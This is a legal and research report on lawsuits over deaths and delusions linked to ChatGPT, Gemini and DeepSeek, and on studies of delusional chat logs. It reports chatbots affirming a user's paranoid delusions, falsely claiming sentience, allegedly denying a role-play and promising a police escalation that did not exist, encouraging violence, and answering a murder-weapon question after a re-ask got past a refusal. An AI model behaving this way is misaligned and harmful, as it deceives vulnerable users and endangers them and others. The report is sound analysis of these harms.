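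The Raines say that ChatGPT should have ended conversations about self-harm, just as it refuses to reproduce copyrighted books. The comparison shows that OpenAI could have made ChatGPT do this, but not that it would have been safer. Some people may tell a chatbot what they have told nobody else, and a flat refusal could leave them with no one to talk to. A less drastic option would be for ChatGPT to keep talking, refuse all help with methods and press the user to contact a person. In September 2025 a group of clinicians urged OpenAI to have ChatGPT respond to any suicidal thought by stating that it is not human and directing the user to someone they trust or a crisis line.

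It is also hard to show what the design was. In ordinary software, an expert can often trace a bad result to a line of code. But National Law Review quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, saying that nobody knows precisely why a model chooses certain words over others. The families will probably have to treat the training, the memory feature and the written rules as the design, and show that a different version would have replied differently.

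The failure-to-warn claim concerns dangers that OpenAI knew or could have known about. The Raines say a proper warning would have let them monitor or prevent Adam's use. A warning could plausibly have changed his parents' behavior, but this is less plausible for Adam, who had already received many messages urging him to get help. OpenAI's terms prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm, but parents could not learn from that ban that the safeguards may weaken with long use.

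Negligence requires a duty of care and a failure to meet it. It depends heavily on foreseeability, or whether a reasonable company would have anticipated this kind of harm. The Raines have strong evidence of this in OpenAI's February 2025 Model Spec, which acknowledged that the assistant "might cause harm by simply following user or developer instructions" and gave self-harm instructions as an example. Foreseeability also weakens the misuse defence, because California law generally expects manufacturers to allow for misuse they can foresee, and it is easy to foresee that a 16-year-old might ignore the terms of service.

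Whether OpenAI owed Adam a legal duty is more contested. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court held that pastors who had counselled a suicidal young man had no legal duty to refer him to a psychiatrist. OpenAI could argue that its duty was no greater than theirs. The Raines would answer that the pastors were accused of doing too little, whereas ChatGPT is accused of making the danger worse.

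### Suicide as an intervening act, and prior illness

A later act can end a defendant's liability even if the death would not have happened without the defendant's conduct. Such an act is called a superseding cause, and courts traditionally treated suicide as one because the person had chosen to die. A California appeal court set out the state's approach in *Tate v. Canonica* (1960). A defendant who negligently causes a mental illness is liable for a suicide if the illness produced an impulse the person could not control, but not if the person understood the act and could have resisted it. If the defendant meant to cause serious distress, the distress need only have been a substantial factor in the suicide.

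OpenAI could rely on the rule for negligence, because Adam planned for weeks and discussed a date, which looks like deliberation. His parents could reply that a 16-year-old who had attempted suicide four times, and had allegedly been drinking, was not in control of himself.

The plaintiffs also have an argument that does not depend on Adam's state of mind. A defendant who had a duty to guard against an act usually cannot use that act as an excuse. California courts have applied this principle to hospitals that admitted patients they knew to be suicidal. The plaintiffs can argue that it also applies to OpenAI if the company had a duty to maintain safeguards for suicidal users, because those safeguards were meant to prevent suicide. OpenAI would answer that it is not a hospital and that Adam was never in its care.

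OpenAI's best precedent may be *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), in which a California appeal court rejected a suit over a young man who died after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's records. The court held that his suicide was not a foreseeable result of the music. But Osbourne knew nothing about that listener, while Adam had told ChatGPT about each of his suicide attempts.

Some of the other families also rely on a state law that makes it a crime to deliberately aid, advise or encourage a suicide. Since the law exists to prevent suicides, it would be odd for a suicide to defeat a claim based on it. But proving intent would be difficult. A model cannot commit a crime, so the families would have to show that people at OpenAI acted deliberately, and those people may never have seen the messages.

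A prior illness does not by itself defeat a claim. Under California's standard jury instructions, jurors must fully compensate an unusually susceptible person, even if a healthier person would not have been harmed. But a defendant pays only for making an existing condition worse, not for harm the condition would have caused anyway. For a suicide, that again depends on whether the person would have died without the chatbot, and when. Jurors can also reduce the damages if they find the person partly at fault.

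A plaintiff's illness can also help his case, because a company can more easily foresee harm to a user who has described his symptoms. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports a suit by a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that he shared his delusions with ChatGPT and that it deepened them.

### The coordinated proceeding

The cases against OpenAI in California now form Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding 5431, or JCCP 5431. It began in November 2025, when lawyers for seven plaintiffs asked for one judge to handle their cases together with the Raines'. Their petition, which the Superior Court of California published with its order, describes eight cases:

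| Person | Age | Alleged harm | Negligence claim based on a criminal law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam Raine | 16 | Death | No |
| Amaurie Lacey | 17 | Death | Yes |
| Zane Shamblin | 23 | Death | Yes |
| Joshua Enneking | 26 or 32 (the petition gives both) | Death | Yes |
| Joe Ceccanti | 48 | Death | Yes |
| Jacob Irwin | 30 | Delusions and suicidal thoughts | No |
| Hannah Madden | 32 | Delusions and suicidal thoughts | No |
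| Allan Brooks | 48 | Delusions | No |

OpenAI supported the petition. The Raines opposed it, as did First County Bank, which is suing over the killing of Suzanne Adams. Judge Stephen Murphy heard the arguments on 30 January 2026 and granted the petition on 3 February, adding the bank's case and three newer ones. He paused all twelve cases until a permanent judge took over, and in the meantime barred new motions that concerned evidence or challenged the complaints. The Raines, who had sued more than two months before the seven other cases were filed, now had to wait for the rest.

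Coordinated cases remain separate lawsuits that juries can hear individually. The lawyers expected to question at least 20 OpenAI staff, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses for the first eight cases alone, so sharing that work avoids a lot of repetition.

The lawyers argued that the cases belonged together because all eight involved GPT-4o and harm in or after April 2025. They attributed every death to "AI-related delusional disorder, suicidal ideation, and death", even Adam's, although his parents' complaint is about suicide and not delusion. One ruling on what OpenAI knew about GPT-4o could serve every plaintiff, but each family will still need its own evidence of causation.

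In a later case, Paul Hebert, who is alive, sued OpenAI in May 2026. He alleges that it failed to respond to four notifications about suicide that he sent the company in 2025, according to Tech Observer. His complaint also concerns the chatbot's replies.

Judge Ethan Schulman now oversees the proceeding and its 33 cases. According to the San Francisco Focal, a central question is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Coverage up to 1 December 2026 mentions no ruling by Schulman on this and no trial date.

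### Joshua Enneking and the promise of escalation

Joshua Enneking died by suicide in August 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His mother, Karen, is suing OpenAI with the help of two law organisations, one of which, Tech Justice Law, describes her allegations in *Enneking v. OpenAI, Inc., OpenAI Holdings, LLC, and Samuel Altman*. She alleges that ChatGPT affirmed his feeling that suicide was the only way out and gave him information he used. She also alleges, as the Raines do not, that ChatGPT told Joshua the chat would go to the police if he described an imminent plan in detail. According to her, he spent hours giving it those details on the day he died, and no one came.

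Her lawyers say no system of human review existed. That claim may be too broad. In its post of 26 August 2025, OpenAI said staff reviewed some threats against other people and could refer them to the police, but that it did not refer cases of self-harm, to respect users' privacy. If that was also the practice when Joshua died, any promise that the police would be told about him was false.

A model can generate such a promise even if nobody programmed it to. Many organisations have emergency procedures, so a model is likely to describe one confidently when asked. Unless the developer supplies the facts about its own procedures, the model may describe procedures that don't exist.

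The allegation goes beyond a failure to act, because a person who expects help may stop looking for it elsewhere. Someone who takes on a task that others then rely on can acquire a legal duty, even if they had none before. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), filed for another plaintiff, includes such a claim, called negligent undertaking. Karen Enneking's listed claims do not include one, although the alleged promise seems to fit it well.

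Someone might ask about police involvement because he hopes for it or because he wants to avoid it. If Joshua knew what would supposedly trigger a call and then told ChatGPT exactly that, he more likely hoped the police would come. The useful comparison is therefore with what he would have done if ChatGPT had truthfully told him that nobody would come. He might have called a relative or a crisis line, or he might have died anyway. The best evidence would be his messages from those last hours, especially any asking whether help was on its way.

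## The killing of Suzanne Adams and research on delusional conversations

On 5 August 2025, police in Greenwich, Connecticut, found the bodies of Suzanne Adams, 83, and her son Stein-Erik Soelberg, 56, in the house they shared. Police said Soelberg had killed his mother and then himself (Fortune, 2025). He had spent months telling ChatGPT about his suspicions of her. Unlike Adam Raine and Joshua Enneking, Adams was not the user. The main accusation is that ChatGPT confirmed her son's delusion.

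### Soelberg's history and his public chats

Soelberg had worked in the technology industry and moved in with his mother after a divorce in 2018. His troubles began long before he used ChatGPT. Futurism, summarising a Wall Street Journal investigation, mentions alcoholism, aggressive outbursts, suicidality and a restraining order filed by his former wife. He began posting about AI on Instagram in October 2024. By the following spring he was increasingly paranoid and telling ChatGPT about a surveillance campaign against him, according to AI Incident Database's *A Troubled Man, His Chatbot and a Murder-Suicide in Old Greenwich* (2025), a copy of the Journal's article.

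He called the chatbot Bobby. When he claimed that his mother and a friend of hers had tried to poison him through his car's air vents, it replied, "Erik, you're not crazy", according to Casiano (2025), in *Former tech executive spoke with ChatGPT before killing mother in Connecticut murder-suicide*. It agreed that the new packaging on a bottle of vodka was consistent with an attempt to kill him, and said that a receipt for Chinese food contained symbols of his mother and a demon. It told him his risk of delusion was "near zero".

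These chats are public because Soelberg posted them himself. The Journal's reporters found dozens of hours of such posts, according to Online Journalism Awards' *The Dangerous Consequences of Chatbot Delusions*. The posts are good evidence of what ChatGPT wrote, since he published them before anyone had a reason to sue. But he chose what to film, and he may have left out replies in which ChatGPT questioned what he said. The Associated Press reported that the public chats contain no specific discussion of killing his mother or himself, and that OpenAI had declined to give her estate the full history. The conversations from his last days, which matter most, may be missing from the public record.

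OpenAI told the Journal that ChatGPT had encouraged Soelberg to contact outside professionals. In the public chats, the reporters found that it suggested he contact emergency services after he wrote that he had been poisoned. This suggestion was a referral to outside help, but it also treated the poisoning as real.

### Why two estates sued

First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued in California state court in San Francisco on 11 December 2025. The defendants include OpenAI, Sam Altman and Microsoft, according to Courthouse News' *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations*. On 29 December Emily Lyons, the administrator of Soelberg's estate, sued OpenAI and Altman in federal court there. She alleges that ChatGPT told Soelberg that he had computer chips in his brain and that people he knew were trying to kill him. She says the deaths "would not have occurred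 but for" his relationship with ChatGPT, according to her complaint as quoted in Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*.

Each estate can sue only over the death of the person it represents, and their interests conflict. The bank can portray Soelberg as a danger that OpenAI made worse, while Lyons has to portray him as a victim. OpenAI can respond to the bank by blaming Soelberg, because California juries may divide the fault between a careless company and a deliberate attacker, which reduces what the company owes for grief and suffering. It can respond to Lyons by arguing that Soelberg's suicide was a superseding cause.

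OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause Lyons's suit because the state case was so similar. Federal courts can defer to a state case only in "exceptional" circumstances, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026. He wrote that whether ChatGPT encourages delusions in a way that caused Adams's death is not necessarily the same question as whether it does so in a way that caused Soelberg's suicide. The claims about warnings could also be decided differently, because they depend on which danger OpenAI knew about, and the danger to Adams "may not be the same risk" as the danger to her son.

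The ruling decided only that both cases could proceed, but its distinction is useful for weighing the evidence. A reply agreeing with Soelberg that his mother had poisoned him is directly relevant to her death. The messages about the afterlife, where he expected to meet Bobby again, may be more relevant to his suicide. He may also have killed himself because he had just killed his mother, in which case ChatGPT contributed to his death only if it contributed to hers.

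### Jonathan Gavalas and Gemini

In a later case, Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old in Florida with no known history of mental illness, started using Google's chatbot Gemini in August 2025 for shopping, writing and travel plans. He died by suicide on 2 October. His father, Joel, sued Google in March 2026. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, also represents Adams's heirs, according to *Google Gemini was a deadly 'AI wife' for this 36-year-old* (O'Brien, 2026).

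*Our Bond Is the Only Thing That's Real* (Chow, 2026) describes the complaint. Gavalas often spoke to Gemini aloud and called it Xia. He came to believe it was conscious, and it allegedly sent him on missions to obtain a body for it. On 29 September, armed with knives, he drove to a site near Miami's airport to intercept a truck that never came. When he sent Gemini a photograph of a car's number plate, Gemini claimed to have looked up the registration and told him that federal agents had followed him home. After the missions failed, it allegedly presented death as the way for them to be together.

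Google told Chow that the conversations were part of a long fantasy role-play. It said in a public statement that Gemini had made clear it was AI and had referred Gavalas to a crisis line many times. But Gavalas's father alleges that when his son asked in August whether they were role-playing, Gemini answered no and called the question a "classic dissociation response". Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide* (2026) reports that the father also alleges his son never asked for the persona.

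Both sides can find support in the transcripts. According to a Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima, Gemini reminded Gavalas several times that it was a language model role-playing, and sometimes tried to end the conversation, but the story then resumed. Jaswant Singh Chail's Replika companion had said it was a robot, and this had equally little lasting effect.

The evidence is better than in Soelberg's case because Joel Gavalas found about 2,000 printed pages of chats on his son's computer. NDTV reports more than 4,700 messages in total. Earlier illness is also a less likely explanation here, though still possible. The son was going through a divorce and faced a domestic violence charge from January 2025, to which he had pleaded not guilty. Some people first become psychotic in their thirties, and the lack of a diagnosis does not show that he was well when he started using Gemini.

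The complaint also alleges that his messages triggered 38 internal flags for sensitive content and that Google never restricted his account. Edelson said it was unclear whether any human reviewer had received the most alarming conversations.

Google asked the court to dismiss the suit in May 2026, arguing that the claims are really about what Gemini wrote rather than how Google designed it (MLex, *Google moves to dismiss US case over Florida man's suicide*, 2026). It also argued that product liability should not apply to a chatbot's changing outputs (Mealey's, *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says*, 2026). No outlet appears to have reported a ruling.

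### How a conversation could build a delusion

The complaints in both cases describe a four-step loop like the one Dohnány and colleagues proposed. It starts when the user states a belief, often only as a suspicion. Soelberg, for instance, noticed that a printer blinked when he walked past and wondered whether it was spying on him.

The model then agrees and adds detail. The detail may do more damage than the agreement, because it can look like independent evidence. When Gavalas sent only a photograph of a number plate, Gemini's reply added a registration and a connection to the airport mission, and said that his instincts had been right.

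Next, the user returns with more to report. If he now believes that agents are following him, he has a reason to check every parked car, and some will look suspicious. By then, the model is continuing a conversation in which the conspiracy is an established fact.

Finally, memory carries the belief into later conversations by storing information from earlier chats and supplying it to the model again. Without this feature, a new chat starts without the old messages, and the model might respond to the same suspicion more sceptically. OpenAI extended ChatGPT's memory across chats in April 2025, and Google made Gemini's memory automatic in August 2025, the month Gavalas started using it. Soelberg's estate blames ChatGPT's memory feature as well as sycophancy.

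Even a user who reasons carefully could go wrong this way. Suppose a man thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that his mother is spying on him, which is odds of 1 to 99. He assumes that a chatbot is three times as likely to agree with him if he is right as if he is wrong. By the standard rule for updating probabilities, each agreement triples his odds. After five agreements they are 243 to 99, a probability of about 71 per cent. But if the chatbot would have agreed either way, its agreement is not evidence, and the probability should stay at 1 per cent. He also treats the five replies as independent evidence, although each reply depends on the ones before it. In 2026 Kartik Chandra and colleagues reported that sycophantic chatbots can produce such spirals even in simulated users who update their beliefs perfectly.

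This explains how a belief could grow, but not why it becomes fixed. The man in the example would change his mind once he learned that the chatbot agrees with everyone, but someone with a delusion might decide that whoever told him this was part of the plot.

### Illness as a cause of both the belief and the heavy use

The same chat logs could exist if the illness came first. People who are becoming manic or psychotic often sleep less, talk or write more, and see special meaning in chance events. A chatbot will keep discussing the same subject with them, even at three in the morning. In that case, the thousands of messages would be a symptom of the illness, and the chatbot's replies would show how it developed without contributing to it.

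Delusions have also long drawn on the technology of their time. In 1919 a psychoanalyst described patients who believed that a distant machine was controlling them, in one case through invisible wires attached to the bed. The machine was imaginary and could not have caused their delusions, but a chatbot can reply to a user and tell him he is right.

Both readings can be partly true. Soelberg's illness might have produced a general belief in surveillance, and ChatGPT's replies might have strengthened that belief or directed it at his mother. But people with persecutory delusions often suspect the relatives they live with, even when no chatbot is involved. To tell the readings apart, researchers would need to know when the first delusional belief appeared, whether heavy chatbot use came before or after it, and whether the belief weakened when the person stopped. The public record of Soelberg's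 life doesn't establish any of this.

### Chat logs from 19 users

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) is the largest close study of such conversations. The researchers collected logs from 19 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbots. Some answered an online survey, and others came through the Human Line Project, a support group for such people. The logs contain 391,562 messages, mostly from conversations with GPT-4o.

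After reading samples of the logs, the researchers wrote 28 codes, such as one for a user's suicidal thoughts and one for a chatbot's claim to be sentient. They used a Gemini model to apply the codes to every message. In a sample of 560 of the model's decisions, 77.9 per cent matched the majority view of human raters. Because errors about suicide and violence matter more, two researchers also read every message flagged for either. They confirmed 69 of the 81 messages flagged for suicidal or self-harm thoughts and 82 of the 133 flagged for violent thoughts.

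The chatbots flattered or affirmed the user in more than 70 per cent of their messages. They attributed great significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5 per cent, and misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2 per cent. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it too within the next three messages. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after romantic messages. These findings fit the proposed mechanism, but the study cannot show whether such replies kept people talking or whether the most attached users prompted more of them.

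The chatbots responded much worse to violent thoughts than to suicidal ones:

| The chatbot's response | After suicidal or self-harm thoughts | After violent thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the user's feelings | 66.2% | 59.6% |
| Discouraged harm, or pointed to outside help for self-harm | 56.4% | 16.7% |
| Encouraged or facilitated harm | 9.9% | 33.3% |

The types of response can overlap, so the columns do not add up to 100 per cent. The paper gives two figures for how often chatbots encouraged violence, one third and 17 per cent. One third is more likely to be right, because it appears in both the introduction and the detailed results, while 17 per cent is almost exactly the rate at which chatbots discouraged violence. The researchers may have copied the wrong number into one sentence.

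In one exchange, a user believed an AI company had killed his AI girlfriend and wrote that he would find a way to kill its staff. The chatbot suggested that he try to resurrect her first and take revenge afterwards. Another summary in the paper describes a participant who believed OpenAI was committing genocide against sentient AI and who died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

The one-in-three figure is not a rate for chatbots in general. The 82 violent messages could come from only a few of the 19 users, or mostly from one. The researchers also excluded logs without signs of delusion, so the study has no comparison group. Heavy users who stayed well might have received just as much flattery, in which case flattery alone could not explain why the others became deluded. Moore and colleagues say that their codes describe these conversations and cannot identify delusional ones. (OpenAI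 and Google donated computing credits to the project, and OpenAI also gave it money.)

### Reports from 185 users and relatives

*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) covers a larger group in less detail. It uses reports that the Human Line Project collected through a form on its website between August 2025 and February 2026. The researchers removed duplicates and reports with too little information, leaving 95 from users and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others. Pairs of raters with clinical experience coded each report without access to the chats or medical records.

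They found delusions in 102 of the 185 reports, or 55.1 per cent. Fifty of those 102 reports described the chatbot validating the person's beliefs. Grandiose delusions were more common than persecutory ones (56.9 against 34.3 per cent), which might reflect the chatbots' flattery. Relationships had broken down in a third of all cases, and 16.8 per cent of the people had lost a job. Four reports described a death by suicide, and five described harm to others.

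These numbers depend on what the form covered. The version for relatives had a direct question about whether the person had called the AI conscious or alive, and belief in AI consciousness was the most common theme among the delusions. It had no question about whether the chatbot had agreed with the person, so the true rate of validation could be higher than 49 per cent. It also had no question about earlier diagnoses, which matters for the rival reading. Across all the reports, 32.4 per cent mentioned a previous psychiatric diagnosis, compared with 54.7 per cent of those from users themselves. Only 8.4 per cent of these users mentioned a psychotic disorder, so many had been ill before, though usually not with psychosis.

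The timing gives some support to the idea that the chatbots contributed to the harm. In most of the 86 reports with a usable date, the harm began between April and September 2025. The sycophantic GPT-4o update and the extended memory both came out that April. But the number of users was also growing, and people who filled in a form from August onwards would tend to report recent events. A stronger test would compare people who received the memory feature early with similar people who received it later.

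Morrin and colleagues call their findings "preliminary signal detection". The term comes from drug safety, where a cluster of reported side effects is a reason to investigate but does not show that the drug caused them or how common they are. The clinicians' judgements were also uncertain. Their agreement was 0.52 on whether a report described delusions and only 0.35 on whether the person had become mentally ill for the first time, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

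The two studies are not fully independent, because both recruited through the Human Line Project and may include some of the same people. The group's chief executive co-authored the second study, although researchers at King's College London did the coding and analysis. Two of those researchers have OpenAI funding for other work. Neither study can show how many users have signs of psychosis, because both began with people who had already reported harm.

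### Clinical records and the term "AI psychosis"

Clinical records avoid part of this problem, because the patients did not join a study to report harm from a chatbot. Moore and colleagues cite Olsen and colleagues, who reviewed psychiatrists' case notes and found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. But the notes contain only what patients mentioned and doctors chose to record. Doctors who never ask about chatbots will miss cases, and doctors who have read about such cases in the news may be too quick to see a connection.

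Joseph Pierre and colleagues described a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot, which assured her she was not crazy. The chatbot's role is hard to judge because she had also been sleeping very little and taking a prescribed stimulant, either of which can contribute to psychosis. Doctors could treat her without deciding how much each factor had contributed.

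Many psychiatrists and researchers dislike the popular term "AI psychosis", because psychosis usually involves more than delusions and can include hallucinations, disorganised speech and difficulty functioning. Moore and colleagues prefer "AI delusions", which describes a symptom rather than a diagnosis. James MacCabe, a psychiatrist at King's College London, told Wired in 2025 that "AI delusional disorder" would be more accurate. Neither of these terms would cover everyone who reports harm, since Morrin's raters found clear delusions in only a little over half of the reports.

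The term also suggests a cause that nobody has established. A doctor who accepted it too readily might tell a patient to stop using the chatbot and overlook bipolar disorder, which needs its own treatment. But a memorable name may help a family recognise what is happening, or prompt a doctor to ask to see the chats. Flathers, Roux and Torous have proposed sorting cases by the role the chatbot plays, which would let doctors record its involvement without first deciding whether it caused the illness.

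## The Florida State University shooting and chatbots as a source of information

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded five near the student union at Florida State University (FSU) in Tallahassee. Prosecutors say he was Phoenix Ikner, then a 20-year-old student, who had been using ChatGPT for about a year. Ikner has pleaded not guilty. His case is mainly about facts that ChatGPT supplied, many of which he could have found elsewhere, rather than beliefs that it confirmed, as in Soelberg's case.

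### What the chat logs contain

The local state attorney's office gave the Florida Phoenix, a news site, more than 13,000 messages between Ikner and ChatGPT, and Orlando Weekly republished the site's review of them. The messages begin in March 2024. Ikner asked almost daily about homework, clothes, haircuts, weight loss and relationships. He made suicidal remarks from the first month on, and on the night before the shooting he wrote that God had given up on him. He asked at least three times about Timothy McVeigh, who killed 168 people by bombing a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995. Nearly a year before the shooting, he asked whether McVeigh might have been right.

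On the morning of the attack, he asked ChatGPT how the country would react to a shooting at FSU and whether it would make the national news. ChatGPT answered both questions, and over about two hours it also answered questions about firearms and when the student union was busiest. At one point it asked what he was planning, but only as part of an offer to help him choose equipment. He asked his last question three minutes before the shooting began.

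Most of these questions have an innocent explanation. Other students may well have asked about school shootings, since there had been one elsewhere two days earlier, and gun owners ask about guns. The questions are much more alarming when one person asks them in a single morning, just after writing that God had abandoned him. ChatGPT had failed to connect Ikner's messages before. It told him, when he asked, that his online relationship with a 15-year-old girl was not legal, but when he later mentioned an online girlfriend, apparently the same girl, it helped him write the kind of message it should have refused to write.

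The logs came from prosecutors rather than from either side in a civil suit, so they are better evidence than the excerpts in most complaints. But the published account is still a journalist's selection from a year of messages.

### The lawsuits and the criminal cases

One of the dead was Tiru Chabba, a 45-year-old father of two from South Carolina. His widow, Vandana Joshi, sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026 for negligence, battery, defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death, according to Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026). She argues in her complaint that OpenAI should have built ChatGPT to alert someone when the police might need to investigate a specific plan for imminent harm, PBS reported.

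OpenAI asked the court in September to dismiss a suit over the shooting. It argued that it could not have known about the gunman's plans and had no legal duty to give a warning that might have stopped him, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Joshi replied in October that the First Amendment does not protect the company, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The court does not appear to have ruled yet.

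Whether OpenAI "could have known" depends partly on whether processing messages with software counts as knowing. OpenAI's software had processed every message, but the company says it identified the account after learning of the shooting, and there is no public sign that any employee read the messages earlier. Negligence depends on what a company should have foreseen, so Joshi can argue that a careful company would have built a system that noticed the pattern. OpenAI can answer that the pattern is obvious only in hindsight. Foreseeability also matters for causation, because American courts often treat another person's deliberate crime as a superseding cause unless the defendant could have foreseen it. Whether a company that notices such a pattern must call the police is a separate question, which the mass shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, raises more directly.

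In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let the families of three murder victims sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of that ruling, that it intended to help criminals. OpenAI has made no such concession, and it did not set out to write for attackers. But ChatGPT wrote its replies for one user who had told it a great deal about himself, unlike a book, which is the same for every reader.

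A survivor filed a separate federal suit against OpenAI in August (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*). A judge has sent Florida's consumer-protection suit back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*).

Florida is also investigating whether OpenAI committed a crime. The state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, said in April 2026 that if ChatGPT were a person "it would be facing charges for murder" (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*). He based this on an initial review of the logs, in which he said Ikner had sought advice on weapons and timing (Michigan Public, *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that his office demanded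 OpenAI's policies and training materials on threats to others, and that the company said it bore no responsibility for the shooting. Uthmeier's remark is a prosecutor's opinion. Helping with a crime is normally a crime only if the helper means to help, and a model's replies do not show what anyone at OpenAI intended.

Ikner's trial will not begin until June 2027, according to *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay* (Chaney, 2026). Prosecutors are seeking the death penalty.

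### Whether a search engine or a book would have served

Reason argues that ChatGPT gave neutral information in reply to questions that did not obviously have a murderous purpose. That is a fair description of most of the individual messages, but less so of the sequence as a whole. The argument also leaves open whether the replies made any difference, which depends on what Ikner, if he was the gunman, would have done without them.

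Some of the answers were easy to get elsewhere. A student could learn when the student union was busy by walking past it, and gun manufacturers publish manuals. A prediction of how people would react to a shooting at his own university was harder to find already written, though he could have guessed the reaction from coverage of earlier attacks.

A chatbot has advantages over a web page when the task is more complicated. It can combine facts from many sources, answer follow-up questions, and correct mistakes that a reader would not have noticed, which helps beginners most. Security researchers use "uplift" to mean the extra ability that a model gives someone who already has the internet. In 2024 RAND, an American research institute, had teams plan a biological attack with or without a language model and found no significant difference in the quality of their plans. That result is now weak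 evidence about chatbots, because the models of late 2026 are far more capable. It is also weak evidence about shootings, which require much less expertise and so leave less for a chatbot to add.

Tone can matter even when every fact is public. Some mass shooters want fame, and ChatGPT's calm prediction of national coverage could encourage such a person even without praise for the idea. News reports about earlier shootings would have given him much the same information, but probably alongside the names of the dead and the grief of their families. If Ikner had asked a person that morning about a shooting at FSU, they might have asked why he wanted to know, and perhaps told someone. ChatGPT may have added little to what a search engine would have provided, but asking it instead of a friend or a librarian removed a chance for someone to notice.

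Whether ChatGPT's answers made a difference also depends on the outcome being considered. Information might not change whether an attack happens but still change where or when it happens, or how severe it is. This could help Joshi, who has to show only that her husband, Chabba, would otherwise have lived. He did not live in Tallahassee, so an attack on another day might well have missed him. If ChatGPT's answers changed the timing, they could be a but-for cause of his death even if the same number of people would have died anyway. The argument fails if Ikner already knew when the building was busy.

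### The Las Vegas explosion and the killing of Angela Shellis

Two other cases show that a chatbot's information may add little for someone who has his own plan. On 1 January 2025 Matthew Livelsberger, a 37-year-old American special forces soldier, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas just before the vehicle exploded. Seven people had minor injuries. Police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives, ammunition and the law on fireworks, according to the Associated Press article *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used ChatGPT* (2025).

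Livelsberger asked ChatGPT his questions over about an hour in the days before the explosion. The police evidence was too thin to support TechSpot's claim that ChatGPT was "instrumental" in the explosion's success. The sheriff said this was, as far as he knew, the first case in the United States of someone using ChatGPT to help build such a device, but officials were still unsure exactly what had set it off (Michigan Public (2025)). A soldier with Livelsberger's training may also have already known much of what he asked. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had given him information already public on the internet, along with warnings against illegal activity, according to a news report copied by the AI Incident Database. His notes called the explosion a "wake up call" for the country and spoke of comrades he had lost and lives he had taken, so his reasons seem to have come from war and politics.

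In October 2025 Tristan Roberts, who had just turned 18, murdered his mother, Angela Shellis, in Prestatyn, Wales. He had asked a chatbot from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek about weapons for a murder, Wales Online reported in *Teenager asked AI 'what's the best weapon for murder'*. The prosecution told the court that the chatbot refused at first but later answered. *Misogynistic teen jailed for life after murdering mother in hammer attack* (Elliott, 2026) reported that it recommended one kind of weapon over another, and Roberts used the recommended kind.

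DeepSeek seems to have influenced at least the choice of weapon. Shellis warned a social worker on 17 October that her son had bought weapons, and on 18 October he bought the one he used to kill her. But if he consulted DeepSeek after that, its answer cannot have influenced the purchase.

There is much less doubt that Roberts had decided to kill his mother for reasons of his own. *Rex –v- Tristan Roberts Sentencing Remarks* (Rowlands, 2026) describes weeks of planning, Discord messages in which Roberts said he would kill her for revenge, and hours of internet research. The judge also accepted a psychiatrist's view that Roberts knew what he was doing and could control himself. Neither the judge's remarks nor the Crown Prosecution Service's *Man sentenced for murdering his mother* (2026) mentions a chatbot, and both could explain the murder without one. That does not prove DeepSeek had no effect,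 since a judge passing sentence is concerned with the killer's guilt and does not need to decide how much a tool was to blame.

### What a refusal can prevent

DeepSeek's first refusal shows that its safeguards could detect a dangerous request from Roberts, but the chatbot later gave him an answer anyway. A refusal protects very little if the user can get round it by asking again. A safer design would make the model more cautious for the rest of the conversation. The FSU case is difficult for a different reason, because a chatbot would normally be right to answer many of the questions Ikner asked.

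Even if the user can't get around a chatbot's refusal, he may still find the information on the internet through a search engine, or ask another chatbot, including models that anyone can download and retrain to answer. A refusal also doesn't alert anyone. But it keeps the chatbot from giving him a tailored answer or treating his plan as an ordinary project, and it may delay him.

How much a delay matters depends on how firm the intention is. Suppose a refusal delays a would-be attacker by two hours. If he has a 1 per cent chance of giving up his plan on any given day, the delay lowers the chance of an attack by less than one in a thousand. If he is in a crisis and has a 30 per cent chance of giving up in any given hour, it lowers the chance by about half, since 0.7 × 0.7 is 0.49. These numbers are invented, but they show why refusals could matter a lot for an impulsive act and hardly at all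 for a murder planned over three weeks. This reasoning holds only if the refusal itself does not make him angrier or more determined.

A chatbot that refused every question about guns or school shootings would fail hunters, journalists, frightened students and people who want to handle a weapon safely. When Ikner combined such questions, a better response might have been to stop answering, ask directly whether he was thinking of hurting anyone, and bring up what he had written the night before, though nobody knows whether that would have changed his mind.

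### Telling a settled plan from a growing one

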